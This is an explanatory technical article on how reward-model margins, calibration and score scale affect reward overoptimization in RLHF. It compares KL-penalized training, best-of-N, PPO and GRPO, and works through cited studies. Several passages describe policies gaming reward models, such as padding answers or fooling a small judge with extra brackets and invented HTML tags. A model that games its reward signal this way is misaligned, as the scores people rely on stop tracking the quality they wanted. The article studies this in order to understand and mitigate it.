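# How margins, calibration and score scale affect the exploitability of reward models

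## How reward models are trained and how policies exploit them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Annotators, who may be people or other AI models, read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to give any response to a prompt a numerical score. The developers then train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to produce high-scoring responses, or sample responses from it and keep the ones that score best.

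The reward model's score is only a proxy for what the annotators wanted. Optimizing the policy hard enough against this score leads it to produce poor responses that score well. How soon that happens depends on the reward model's size and training data, and perhaps also on the settings that determine how large its scores are and how widely they spread.

### From preference pairs to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. Each competitor has a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as *e* raised to a score *r*, and the formula becomes

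P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, it turns 0 into 0.5, 2 into 0.88, and −2 into 0.12. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, called the score gap.

The Bradley-Terry model is a formula for contests, and applying it to annotators requires assumptions, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out. Every response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the larger sum, and the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. (Using a normal distribution instead gives an older model, Thurstone's of 1927.) The logistic assumption gives the score a unit, because it measures gaps in quality against the usual disagreement among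 annotators. A gap of 1.1 points means that three annotators in four would choose the better response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement rates among human annotators at 60–75%.

Preference datasets also differ from sport in how often each contestant is compared. In the chatbot arena that Sun and colleagues use for contrast, 130 language models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, about 26,000 per model, so each model has a long record of its own. A response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison. The reward model has to infer its score from the text by generalizing from other pairs, and it can generalize wrongly.

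To build one, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number. The loss for a single pair is

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one).

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.5 and the rejected one −0.5. The gap is 2, the model's implied probability for the annotator's choice is 0.881, and the loss is −log 0.881 = 0.127. The loss would be 0.693 if the scores were equal and 2.127 if they were swapped. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, commonly in a single pass through the data to guard against overfitting (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

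Adding 10 to both scores makes them 11.5 and 9.5, but the gap is still 2 and the loss is still 0.127. The same is true of any constant, and the constant can differ between prompts, as long as both responses in each pair answer the same prompt. A score on its own therefore has "no intrinsic probabilistic meaning" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). A response that scores 7 might be the best for one prompt and the worst for another.

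Multiplying the scores, unlike adding a constant to them, changes the loss. Doubling the original scores makes the gap 4, which raises the implied probability to 0.982 and cuts the loss to 0.018. Halving them gives a gap of 1, a probability of 0.731 and a loss of 0.313. Neither change affects the order of the responses. On a pair that the model orders incorrectly, doubling the scores raises the loss from 2.127 to 4.018. The loss therefore does not constrain the offset of the scores, but it does influence their scale, through the balance between pairs that the model orders correctly and pairs that it does not.

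### Two ways of optimizing against the scores

The first way is reinforcement learning. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. Developers therefore usually charge a price for distance, and maximize

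E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π produces, and π₀ the starting policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as they part. The KL coefficient β sets the price. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular regularizer in RLHF as of 2026.

In practice, the training code applies the penalty to each response by subtracting β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) from its score. A response that has become twice as likely as it was at the start of training loses 0.69β, and one that is ten times as likely loses 2.3β. The penalty's effect therefore depends on the size of the scores relative to β.

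Best-of-N sampling, the second way, involves no training of the policy at all. One draws N responses to a prompt, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard formula for the distance of this procedure from the starting policy is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence between best-of-N and the initial policy is 5.9 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for N = 1,000 and 10 nats for N = 60,000. Each tenfold increase in N adds only about 2.3 nats, so best-of-N stays fairly close to the initial policy even with many samples. It also uses only the order of the scores.

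KL distance is a good measure of optimization within reinforcement learning or within best-of-N, but a poor way to compare the two. Reinforcement learning requires a far larger KL distance than best-of-N to produce the same gain in quality, and also to produce the same loss.

### Overoptimization and the gold-model experiment

Overoptimization is the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the scores no longer track what people wanted. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than plain ones, and rare tokens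 that the policy repeats because an accident of reward-model training made them score well.

Tracking how a policy exploits a reward model requires knowing the true quality of its responses at many points during optimization, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Later experimenters have used a method that originated with this design.

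The researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the "gold" model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. The policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, the gold model scored both, and the researchers always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, however small the difference. This gave 100,000 comparisons. They held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and recorded both the gold and proxy rewards as the policy moved away from its starting point.

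Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first, then peaked and fell. They could fit simple curves to the gold reward as a function of KL distance. Training the proxy on more preference data led to higher gold rewards and a smaller decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance.

Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then scores, on average, 1 point above average on the gold model. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but more proxy reward still means more gold reward, without limit. For the gold reward to fall, the relation between the two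 has to change as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues think this is mostly what happened, because the responses became less like those the proxy was trained on and the patterns it learned no longer held. In their example, the longer answer was always the better one in the training pairs, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it well past the point where more words help.

One limit of this design is that the gold model is also a neural network, so its mistakes may resemble the proxy's. The experiment also doesn't capture the difference between what annotators mark and what people actually want. The labeling method complicates the study of scores in particular. Gao and colleagues always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, which discarded information about how confident the gold model was and left the proxies' implied probabilities miscalibrated. They corrected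 for this by rescaling the proxy scores after the experiments.

Later versions of the experiment differ in how they label comparisons. Coste and colleagues rebuilt it with openly available models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion, and ran it both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels flipped. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For part of the work, each label was drawn at random with the Bradley–Terry probability implied by the gold scores, so when two scores were close, the label often favoured the lower-scoring response. As a result, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. This resembles human annotation more closely than a fixed error rate does, because people disagree most about responses of similar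 quality. With both noiseless and random labels, the best gold reward achieved grew very slowly with the amount of data, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### Accuracy, calibration and scale

People who call one reward model better than another may have any of three properties in mind.

Most benchmarks report ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. This figure depends on which pairs are used. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a benchmark's pairs can differ substantially from the responses a policy produces in training, in which case the benchmark figure may be misleading.

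A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities implied by its score gaps match how often responses actually win. For example, among pairs where the model implies a 70% chance that the first response wins, that response should win about 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the difference between the mean prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, computed it for reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark built around picking the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but the relationship was imperfect and was weakest in mathematics and in following precise instructions.

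Score scale is how widely the scores spread over the responses to a prompt. One measure is reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses that the current policy is likely to give. Multiplying every score by a positive constant c multiplies the variance by c² but does not change accuracy.

Four responses to one prompt are enough to show the difference. The second model's scores are five times the first's.

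| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Score of B | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Score of C | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Score of D | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Implied chance that A beats B | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Implied chance that A beats D | 0.77 | 0.998 |
| Variance, all four equally likely | 0.2 | 5.0 |

Both models rank the options in the order A, B, C, D, so their accuracy is identical whatever the correct ranking is. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 77% prefer A to D, Model 1 is calibrated on those pairs and Model 2 is far too confident. If the annotators are nearly unanimous, Model 2 is better calibrated. The right scale depends on how much the annotators disagree, so a small scale does not guarantee good calibration.

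This kind of calibration is easy to add after training. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations with users, fitted a multiplier and an offset on half of a benchmark to convert score gaps into probabilities. The calibration error on the other half was below 3%. The fit left the scores unchanged, so the responses kept the same ranking.

Whether a reward model's scores matter beyond their order depends on the optimization method. Sun and colleagues argue that order is what matters, since any reward model that ranks responses correctly will identify the good ones. This is clearly right for best-of-N, but Razin and colleagues proved that correct ranking is not enough for reinforcement learning. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce.

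However, a policy that trains slowly can still learn to exploit the reward model. Suppose sampling produces a fifth response, E, full of confident padding of a kind absent from the training pairs, and Model 1 scores it 0.8 while Model 2 scores it 4.0. Both models rank E first, so best-of-N picks it under either one. Reinforcement learning also pushes the policy towards E under either model, though at the same β the pull against the penalty is five times as strong under Model 2.

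Developers can flatten a reward model's scores or better calibrate its probabilities in several ways. These changes may affect the model's exploitability, meaning how early and how far gold reward falls behind proxy reward when a policy moves a given KL distance while optimizing against the model. One possibility is that they make the model harder to exploit, so that the policy keeps more gold reward at the same KL distance and gold reward peaks higher or later. Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they enlarged the proxy model.

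The other possibility is that the reward model is only slower to optimize, so the policy takes more steps to move the same distance, and gold reward still falls at the same point. Gao and colleagues found this when they varied the KL coefficient. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early, though they caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. After the same number of training steps, a reward model that is slower to optimize can look like one that is harder to exploit, because both show less overoptimization than before.

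## Which optimizers respond to score scale

Whether smaller scores protect against exploitation depends on the optimizer as well as the reward model. If a developer halves every score, best-of-N sampling still returns the same responses. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, produces a policy closer to the reference policy, though this effect may disappear if the training code standardizes the scores first.

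### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, KL-penalized training looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))],

where the sum runs over all responses y and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. This problem has an exact solution, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives in a few lines. Attach a multiplier λ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

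r(y) − β · (log π(y) − log π₀(y) + 1) + λ = 0.

The terms that do not depend on y only affect the normalization, so solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response starts from its original probability and gains a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and with results that Todorov and Kappen obtained in control theory in the 2000s.

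Adding a constant to every score multiplies every term, and Z, by the same factor, so it has no effect. Multiplying every score by c turns the exponent into c·r(y)/β, which is what the original scores would give with a KL coefficient of β/c. Multiplying the scores by c is therefore the same as dividing β by c. A real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, but the equivalence doesn't depend on that, because it already holds for the objective:

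c · E[r] − β · KL = c · (E[r] − (β/c) · KL).

The factor c in front doesn't change which policy is best.

In this example, a prompt has three possible responses. The starting policy gives a plain answer with probability 0.90, a better answer with probability 0.09, and an exploit with probability 0.01. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 4. Their true quality is 0, 1 and −1, so the reward model is right about the first two but overrates the exploit by 5. The optimal policies are as follows.

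| Multiplier on the scores, at β = 1 | Equivalent β for the original scores | Plain | Better | Exploit | KL | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.872 | 0.106 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.085 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.802 | 0.132 | 0.066 | 0.08 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.532 | 0.145 | 0.323 | 0.91 | −0.178 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.950 | 4.20 | −0.929 |

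With the original scores and β = 1, the exploit's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.32. Halving the scores lowers it to 0.07. Keeping the original scores and setting β = 2 gives exactly the same policy, so the drop doesn't show that the rescaled reward model is safer.

The table also shows a small case of overoptimization, in which gold reward rises a little, peaks and then falls while the policy increasingly uses the exploit. Rescaling the scores only changes where on this path the policy ends up. At a KL divergence of 0.91, the gold reward is −0.178 for every combination of scale and β that leads there. A fair test of any setting that shrinks scores therefore has to compare policies at equal KL.

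The equivalence holds separately for each prompt. If a reward model spreads its scores five times as widely on one prompt as on another, the same β acts as a penalty one fifth as strong on the first prompt. Adjusting β can therefore undo a uniform change of scale, but not one that varies across prompts.

Scale can also affect training speed. Multiplying the objective by c multiplies its gradient by c, so plain gradient ascent takes steps c times as long. Optimizers such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, remove most of this effect. Without a KL penalty, scale affects only the step size, because rescaling doesn't change which response scores highest. Lambert lists several recipes for training reasoning models that have dropped the penalty, partly because the rewards there are less prone to overoptimization.

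### Best-of-N uses only the order

If a function f is strictly increasing, the response with the highest score r also has the highest f(r), so best-of-N selects the same response. Halving the scores, cubing them or compressing them into a narrow range makes no difference, provided that no two scores become equal.

In the example, best-of-N returns the exploit whenever it is among the samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N, or about 10% for N = 10 and 63% for N = 100. These probabilities are the same whether the scores are (0, 1, 4), (0, 0.5, 2) or (0, 0.001, 0.002). Changing the scores would lower them only if it moved the exploit below another response.

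Razin and colleagues prove in an appendix that a perfectly accurate reward model is therefore the best possible one for best-of-N.

A softer version of best-of-N does respond to scale. It draws N responses and picks one at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows how a sharpness setting moves this procedure between sampling from the starting policy and ordinary best-of-N. Suppose the samples are one plain answer, one better answer and one exploit. With weights of e^r, the procedure picks the exploit 94% of the time. Halving either the scores or the sharpness reduces this to 74%.

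When the KL penalty is very weak, reinforcement learning uses almost only the order of the scores. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each score with its fractional rank among the starting policy's responses, then applies one of a family of transformations. The KL divergence between the optimal policies for any two of these transformations shrinks in proportion to β, the penalty's strength, as β approaches zero. With almost no penalty, the policy concentrates on the top-ranked responses, and how far they outscore the others matters little.

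### What standardization removes

Most policy-gradient training code weights each response by its advantage, an estimate of how much better the response did than expected, rather than by its raw score. PPO estimates the expected reward with a separate value network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Many implementations then standardize by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The effect on score scale depends on whether they do this before or after applying the KL penalty.

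PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward, compute the advantages, and then optionally standardize them over the batch, as in Lambert's pseudocode. Standardization divides the score and the penalty by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. Halving the scores therefore still amounts to doubling β, and standardization only keeps the typical step size constant.

Some implementations standardize the scores over the batch before subtracting the KL penalty. Halving the scores then has no effect, because their standard deviation halves too. The KL coefficient sets how many standard deviations of score, rather than how many points, are subtracted per unit of KL. Differences between prompts remain, because the code divides every prompt's scores by the same number.

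GRPO removes these differences as well. Its standard form computes

advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where the group is the set of responses to one prompt and ε is a tiny constant, such as 0.0001, that prevents division by zero. The KL penalty enters the loss separately. Suppose a group consists of two plain answers, one better answer and one exploit, with scores 0, 0, 1 and 4. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation 1.89, so the advantages are −0.66, −0.66, −0.13 and 1.45. Halving the scores halves both the mean and the standard deviation and leaves the advantages as they were. The constant ε matters only if the scores of a group are almost identical.

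GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so uniformly flattening a reward model before training adds no restraint. Relative to the original scores, the penalty is weakest on the prompts where scores differ least. Dividing a group's scores by a standard deviation of 0.02 has the same effect on the balance between score and penalty as multiplying β by 0.02.

If small differences in reward within a group are mostly noise, GRPO amplifies the noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in language models trained to recommend films, books and music. In one variant, the reward for a title was the share of users in an online thread who had suggested it. When only one answer in a group matched a suggested title, dividing by the standard deviation gave that answer the same advantage whether one of 40 users had named the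 title or all 40 had. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Li and colleagues call this a worst case, since a variant with a control on response length trained normally on another model. With rewards of only 0 or 1 and groups of eight, the standard deviation varies by at most a factor of 1.51 among groups that contain both rewards. A reward model's scores are continuous, so their standard deviation has no such bound.

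Standardization preserves the relative spacing of the scores. Lowering the exploit's score from 4 to 2 keeps the order in the example group but changes the advantages to −0.78, −0.78, 0.26 and 1.31. The better answer's advantage goes from slightly negative to positive, so the update now makes that answer more likely. Methods that squash high scores can therefore affect GRPO, even though a uniform rescaling cannot.

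*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so GRPO uses only their order. In larger groups, the division had a less regular effect. It shifted the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and 9-billion-parameter policies ended up within 0.01 of the predicted values.

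The table compares the arrangements, ignoring ε.

| Method | Multiplying every score by c | Wider scores on one prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | No effect | No effect |
| KL-penalized training on raw scores | Same as dividing β by c | Weaker effective penalty on that prompt |
| PPO, penalty subtracted before standardization | Same as dividing β by c | Weaker effective penalty on that prompt |
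| Batch-standardized scores, penalty subtracted afterwards | Cancels | Weaker effective penalty on that prompt |
| GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation | Cancels | Cancels |
| Dr. GRPO, which omits the division | Same as dividing β by c | Weaker effective penalty on that prompt |

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", drops the division by the standard deviation because it gives some prompts more weight than others. When answers are graded right or wrong, the division weights a prompt with success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). A prompt that the policy answers correctly 5% of the time therefore gets 2.3 times the weight of one it answers correctly half the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the same bias as a change in the training objective from p to 2·arcsin(√p). The bias may be useful, since Lambert notes that hard prompts with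 one or two correct samples can be valuable to learn from.

The choice between Dr. GRPO and the standard method made little difference in a small test. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard method, a difference about as large as the spread between the runs. The rewards in this test came from checking answers. There is more reason for caution with a reward model, because small differences in its scores may not reflect real differences in quality.

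### Reward variance and the speed of training

The scale–β equivalence describes the policy that training ends with, while Razin and colleagues studied how long training takes to make progress. They relate this time to reward variance, which equals half the average squared score gap between two independent samples from the policy. In the three-response example, the variance is 0.233 under the starting policy, and halving the scores reduces it to 0.058.

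Low variance in scores slows policy gradient training. The gradient raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to their distance from the average. If all the likely responses score about the same, the gradient is close to zero.

A small gradient could in principle grow quickly once training begins. Razin and colleagues proved that it does not, because low variance makes the higher derivatives of the objective small too. Let t be the training time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by a chosen amount γ, and V the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. For scores between −1 and 1, they show that

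t ≥ C · V^(−1/3).

The factor C depends on γ, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. If C stays the same, dividing all scores by 10 cuts the variance by a factor of 100 and raises this minimum time by a factor of about 4.6. The bound is useful for showing this trend but not for forecasting training time, because C contains the inverse square of the response length, which makes the minimum very small for long responses. The proof also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

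The bound applies to any measured reward, including the gold reward. A reward model with low variance delays real improvement as well as exploitation, so low variance doesn't make it safe.

Reward variance also barely reflects rare responses. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds almost nothing to the variance, even if the reward model gives it the highest possible score. Best-of-N with 10,000 samples would still find it 63% of the time. High variance doesn't guarantee quality either. In the three-response example, about two thirds of the variance comes from pairs that include the exploit, so much of the training signal comes from the reward model's mistake.

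#### An accurate model can be a slow teacher

The same researchers use the bound to show that accuracy doesn't determine how fast a policy improves. For any starting policy, they construct two reward models. One ranks every response correctly but gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. The other scores a single good response far above everything else and puts nearly all the remaining pairs in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, the second model's accuracy is at most 0.2%.

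Gold reward can take arbitrarily long to rise with the perfectly accurate reward model, but with the inaccurate one the time is at most proportional to the inverse of the good response's initial probability. The proof covers only a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for each response, and requires a small enough KL coefficient. A more general version shows that, at almost every level of accuracy, gold reward rises slowly with some reward models and quickly with others.

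The inaccurate reward model in this construction trains the policy quickly because the one output it scores far above the rest happens to be good. If that output had been an exploit, the policy would have learned the exploit just as quickly. The theorem shows that accuracy is not a sufficient measure of a reward model, but it isn't a reason to prefer inaccurate ones.

Two starting policies of equal quality can learn faster from different reward models because they can produce different responses. A reward model may clearly separate the likely responses of one policy but give those of the other almost identical scores. Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy, so a benchmark that tests only the reward model cannot measure it.

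#### Experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold model and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. They trained five reward models on pairs that the gold model had labelled. The five differed in how many of their training prompts had responses sampled from the policy rather than taken from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth model kept the gold model's ranking but compressed the gaps between its scores. They put all the models on a common scale, so the remaining differences in variance reflect how well each one separates the policy's responses.

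| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy for six passes over the prompts with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The compressed model had perfect accuracy but raised gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised gold reward faster than training on the gold model.

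After one pass, reward variance correlated with the increase in proxy reward at 0.98 and with the increase in gold reward at 0.83. Accuracy on the policy's responses correlated with the gold increase at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gold increase, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the researchers designed one of them to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation is not evidence that accuracy is harmful in general.

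The early advantage didn't last. With enough training on an imperfect reward model, gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on the more accurate models also usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. Accuracy therefore mattered more than variance for how much the policy improved per unit of KL divergence, although variance was the better guide to early speed.

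A second set of experiments used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters and several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in proxy reward. It was also inaccurate, with the lowest benchmark score of the four, and the increase did not carry over to gold reward.

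Razin and colleagues tried multiplying the scores to correct for low variance, but in preliminary experiments this left the trends unchanged. Their explanation is that when the variance is low, random error can dominate a gradient estimated from a few samples, and a larger scale amplifies the error along with the signal. Rescaling cannot improve how clearly a reward model distinguishes the policy's responses, which is the property that matters.

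### Flat scores and flat regions of parameter space

Researchers also use the word "flat" for regions of the policy's parameter space where the average score is high and stays high under small changes to the parameters. Such a region may be a good place for training to end, although flatness in the reward model's scores, which is a different property, slows training down.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) argues that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks. If similar responses have similar true quality, a large score gap between two of them indicates an error in the reward model. A policy on a sharp peak is more likely to produce such pairs. The paper derives a lower bound on the resulting error, measured as extra Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's responses. The bound grows with the frequency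 of these pairs and the size of their score gaps. The proof assumes a continuous response space and a Gaussian policy, so for language models it is more of a motivation than a guarantee.

Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective, so training favours parameters where the slope is small. The code computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two. In the mathematics experiments, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

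Gradient regularization also responds to score scale. Multiplying the scores by c multiplies the expected reward by c but the squared gradient by c², so the regularization becomes c times as strong relative to the reward. The researchers trained with a variant of Dr. GRPO that preserves the scale of the scores.

#### Resetting the reference policy

In the study, the researchers periodically replaced the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. If each round of training reached its optimum, each round would multiply the probabilities by exp(r/β), and after i rounds the policy would be proportional to π₀ · exp(i·r/β). This is equivalent to dividing β by i or multiplying the scores by i. In the three-response example, two rounds at β = 2 would give the exploit a probability of 0.32, the same as one round at β = 1.

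In actual training, however, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy summarizing Reddit posts beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% without them, according to the gold model. Resets also helped a larger Pythia policy and a small Qwen policy, but not a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy (82.0% with resets, 82.5% without). Lowering β with a fixed reference did not match the resets at any setting the researchers tried.

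Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the path training takes. Within each round, the gradient shrank after the reward levelled off, along with the sharpness of the policy's position and the proxy's error on its responses. The result is consistent with the equivalence between halving the scores and doubling β, which give the same objective at every step, but it shows that two procedures with the same theoretical optimum can produce policies of quite different quality.

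#### Regularizing the gradient directly

The researchers then compared explicit gradient regularization against a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using Qwen 2.5 policies. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The researchers report win rates against reference responses.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
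| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

In repeated runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the advantage was largest when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better.

Exploitation was clearest on school mathematics problems judged by a small language model. Without regularization, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient norm rose as the exploitation began. The true accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without regularization, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization.

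These results suggest that favouring flat regions can make a given reward model harder to exploit, which uniformly shrinking its scores cannot do. However, Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that regularization could steer the policy towards maxima that are flat but wrong, although they saw no such case. A small gradient is also weak evidence of safety when the reward model's scores are compressed, because the gradient is then small everywhere, including near an exploit.

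## Hard labels, softened labels and the growth of scores

The scale of a reward model's scores depends largely on the labels in its training data. A hard label records one response as preferred with probability 1, even if the annotator hesitated. Training on hard labels is still standard, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses reward models trained this way for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer.

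For a pair that annotators always label the same way, the ordinary loss, −log σ(gap), keeps falling as the gap grows. It is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and no finite gap minimizes it.

The push towards wider gaps weakens quickly, however. The slope of the loss is −σ(−gap), whose size is the probability that the model still gives to the rejected response. If training could move one gap g freely in very small steps, starting from zero, then after t units of training it would satisfy

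g + e^g = t + 1.

The gap would be about 4.6 at t = 100, 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 9.2 at t = 10,000. Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 points.

Conflicting labels limit this growth. If a share p of annotators prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest at a score gap of log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85 for p = 0.7. Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, but the labels of similar pairs can conflict. Pairs that the model orders incorrectly also limit the scale of the scores. However, a large network that trains for long enough can memorize the labels, which removes the limit.

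*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports this growth in 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. After about 10,000 steps, the great majority of the implied probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The scores also jumped at the end of each pass through the data, although the average difference between chosen and rejected responses barely changed. Raising every response's score by the same amount does not change the optimal policy.

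### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 with 1 − ε. The loss becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(gap) − ε · log σ(−gap).

Its slope is σ(gap) − (1 − ε). Setting this to zero gives a finite optimum:

gap = log((1 − ε)/ε).

| ε | Optimal gap | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Approaches 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.90 |

Because log σ(gap) − log σ(−gap) equals the gap, the smoothed loss can be written as −log σ(gap) + ε · gap, which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty of ε for each point of gap. *GRAM* (2025), which trains reward models that generate text, likewise shows that its form of smoothing is equivalent to Bradley–Terry training with an added regularization term.

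The meaning of ε varies between papers. *RRPO* (2025), a study of emotional speech synthesis, spreads ε evenly over all classes, including the correct one. With two classes, an ε of 0.1 gives a target of 0.95, the same as an ε of 0.05 in the table.

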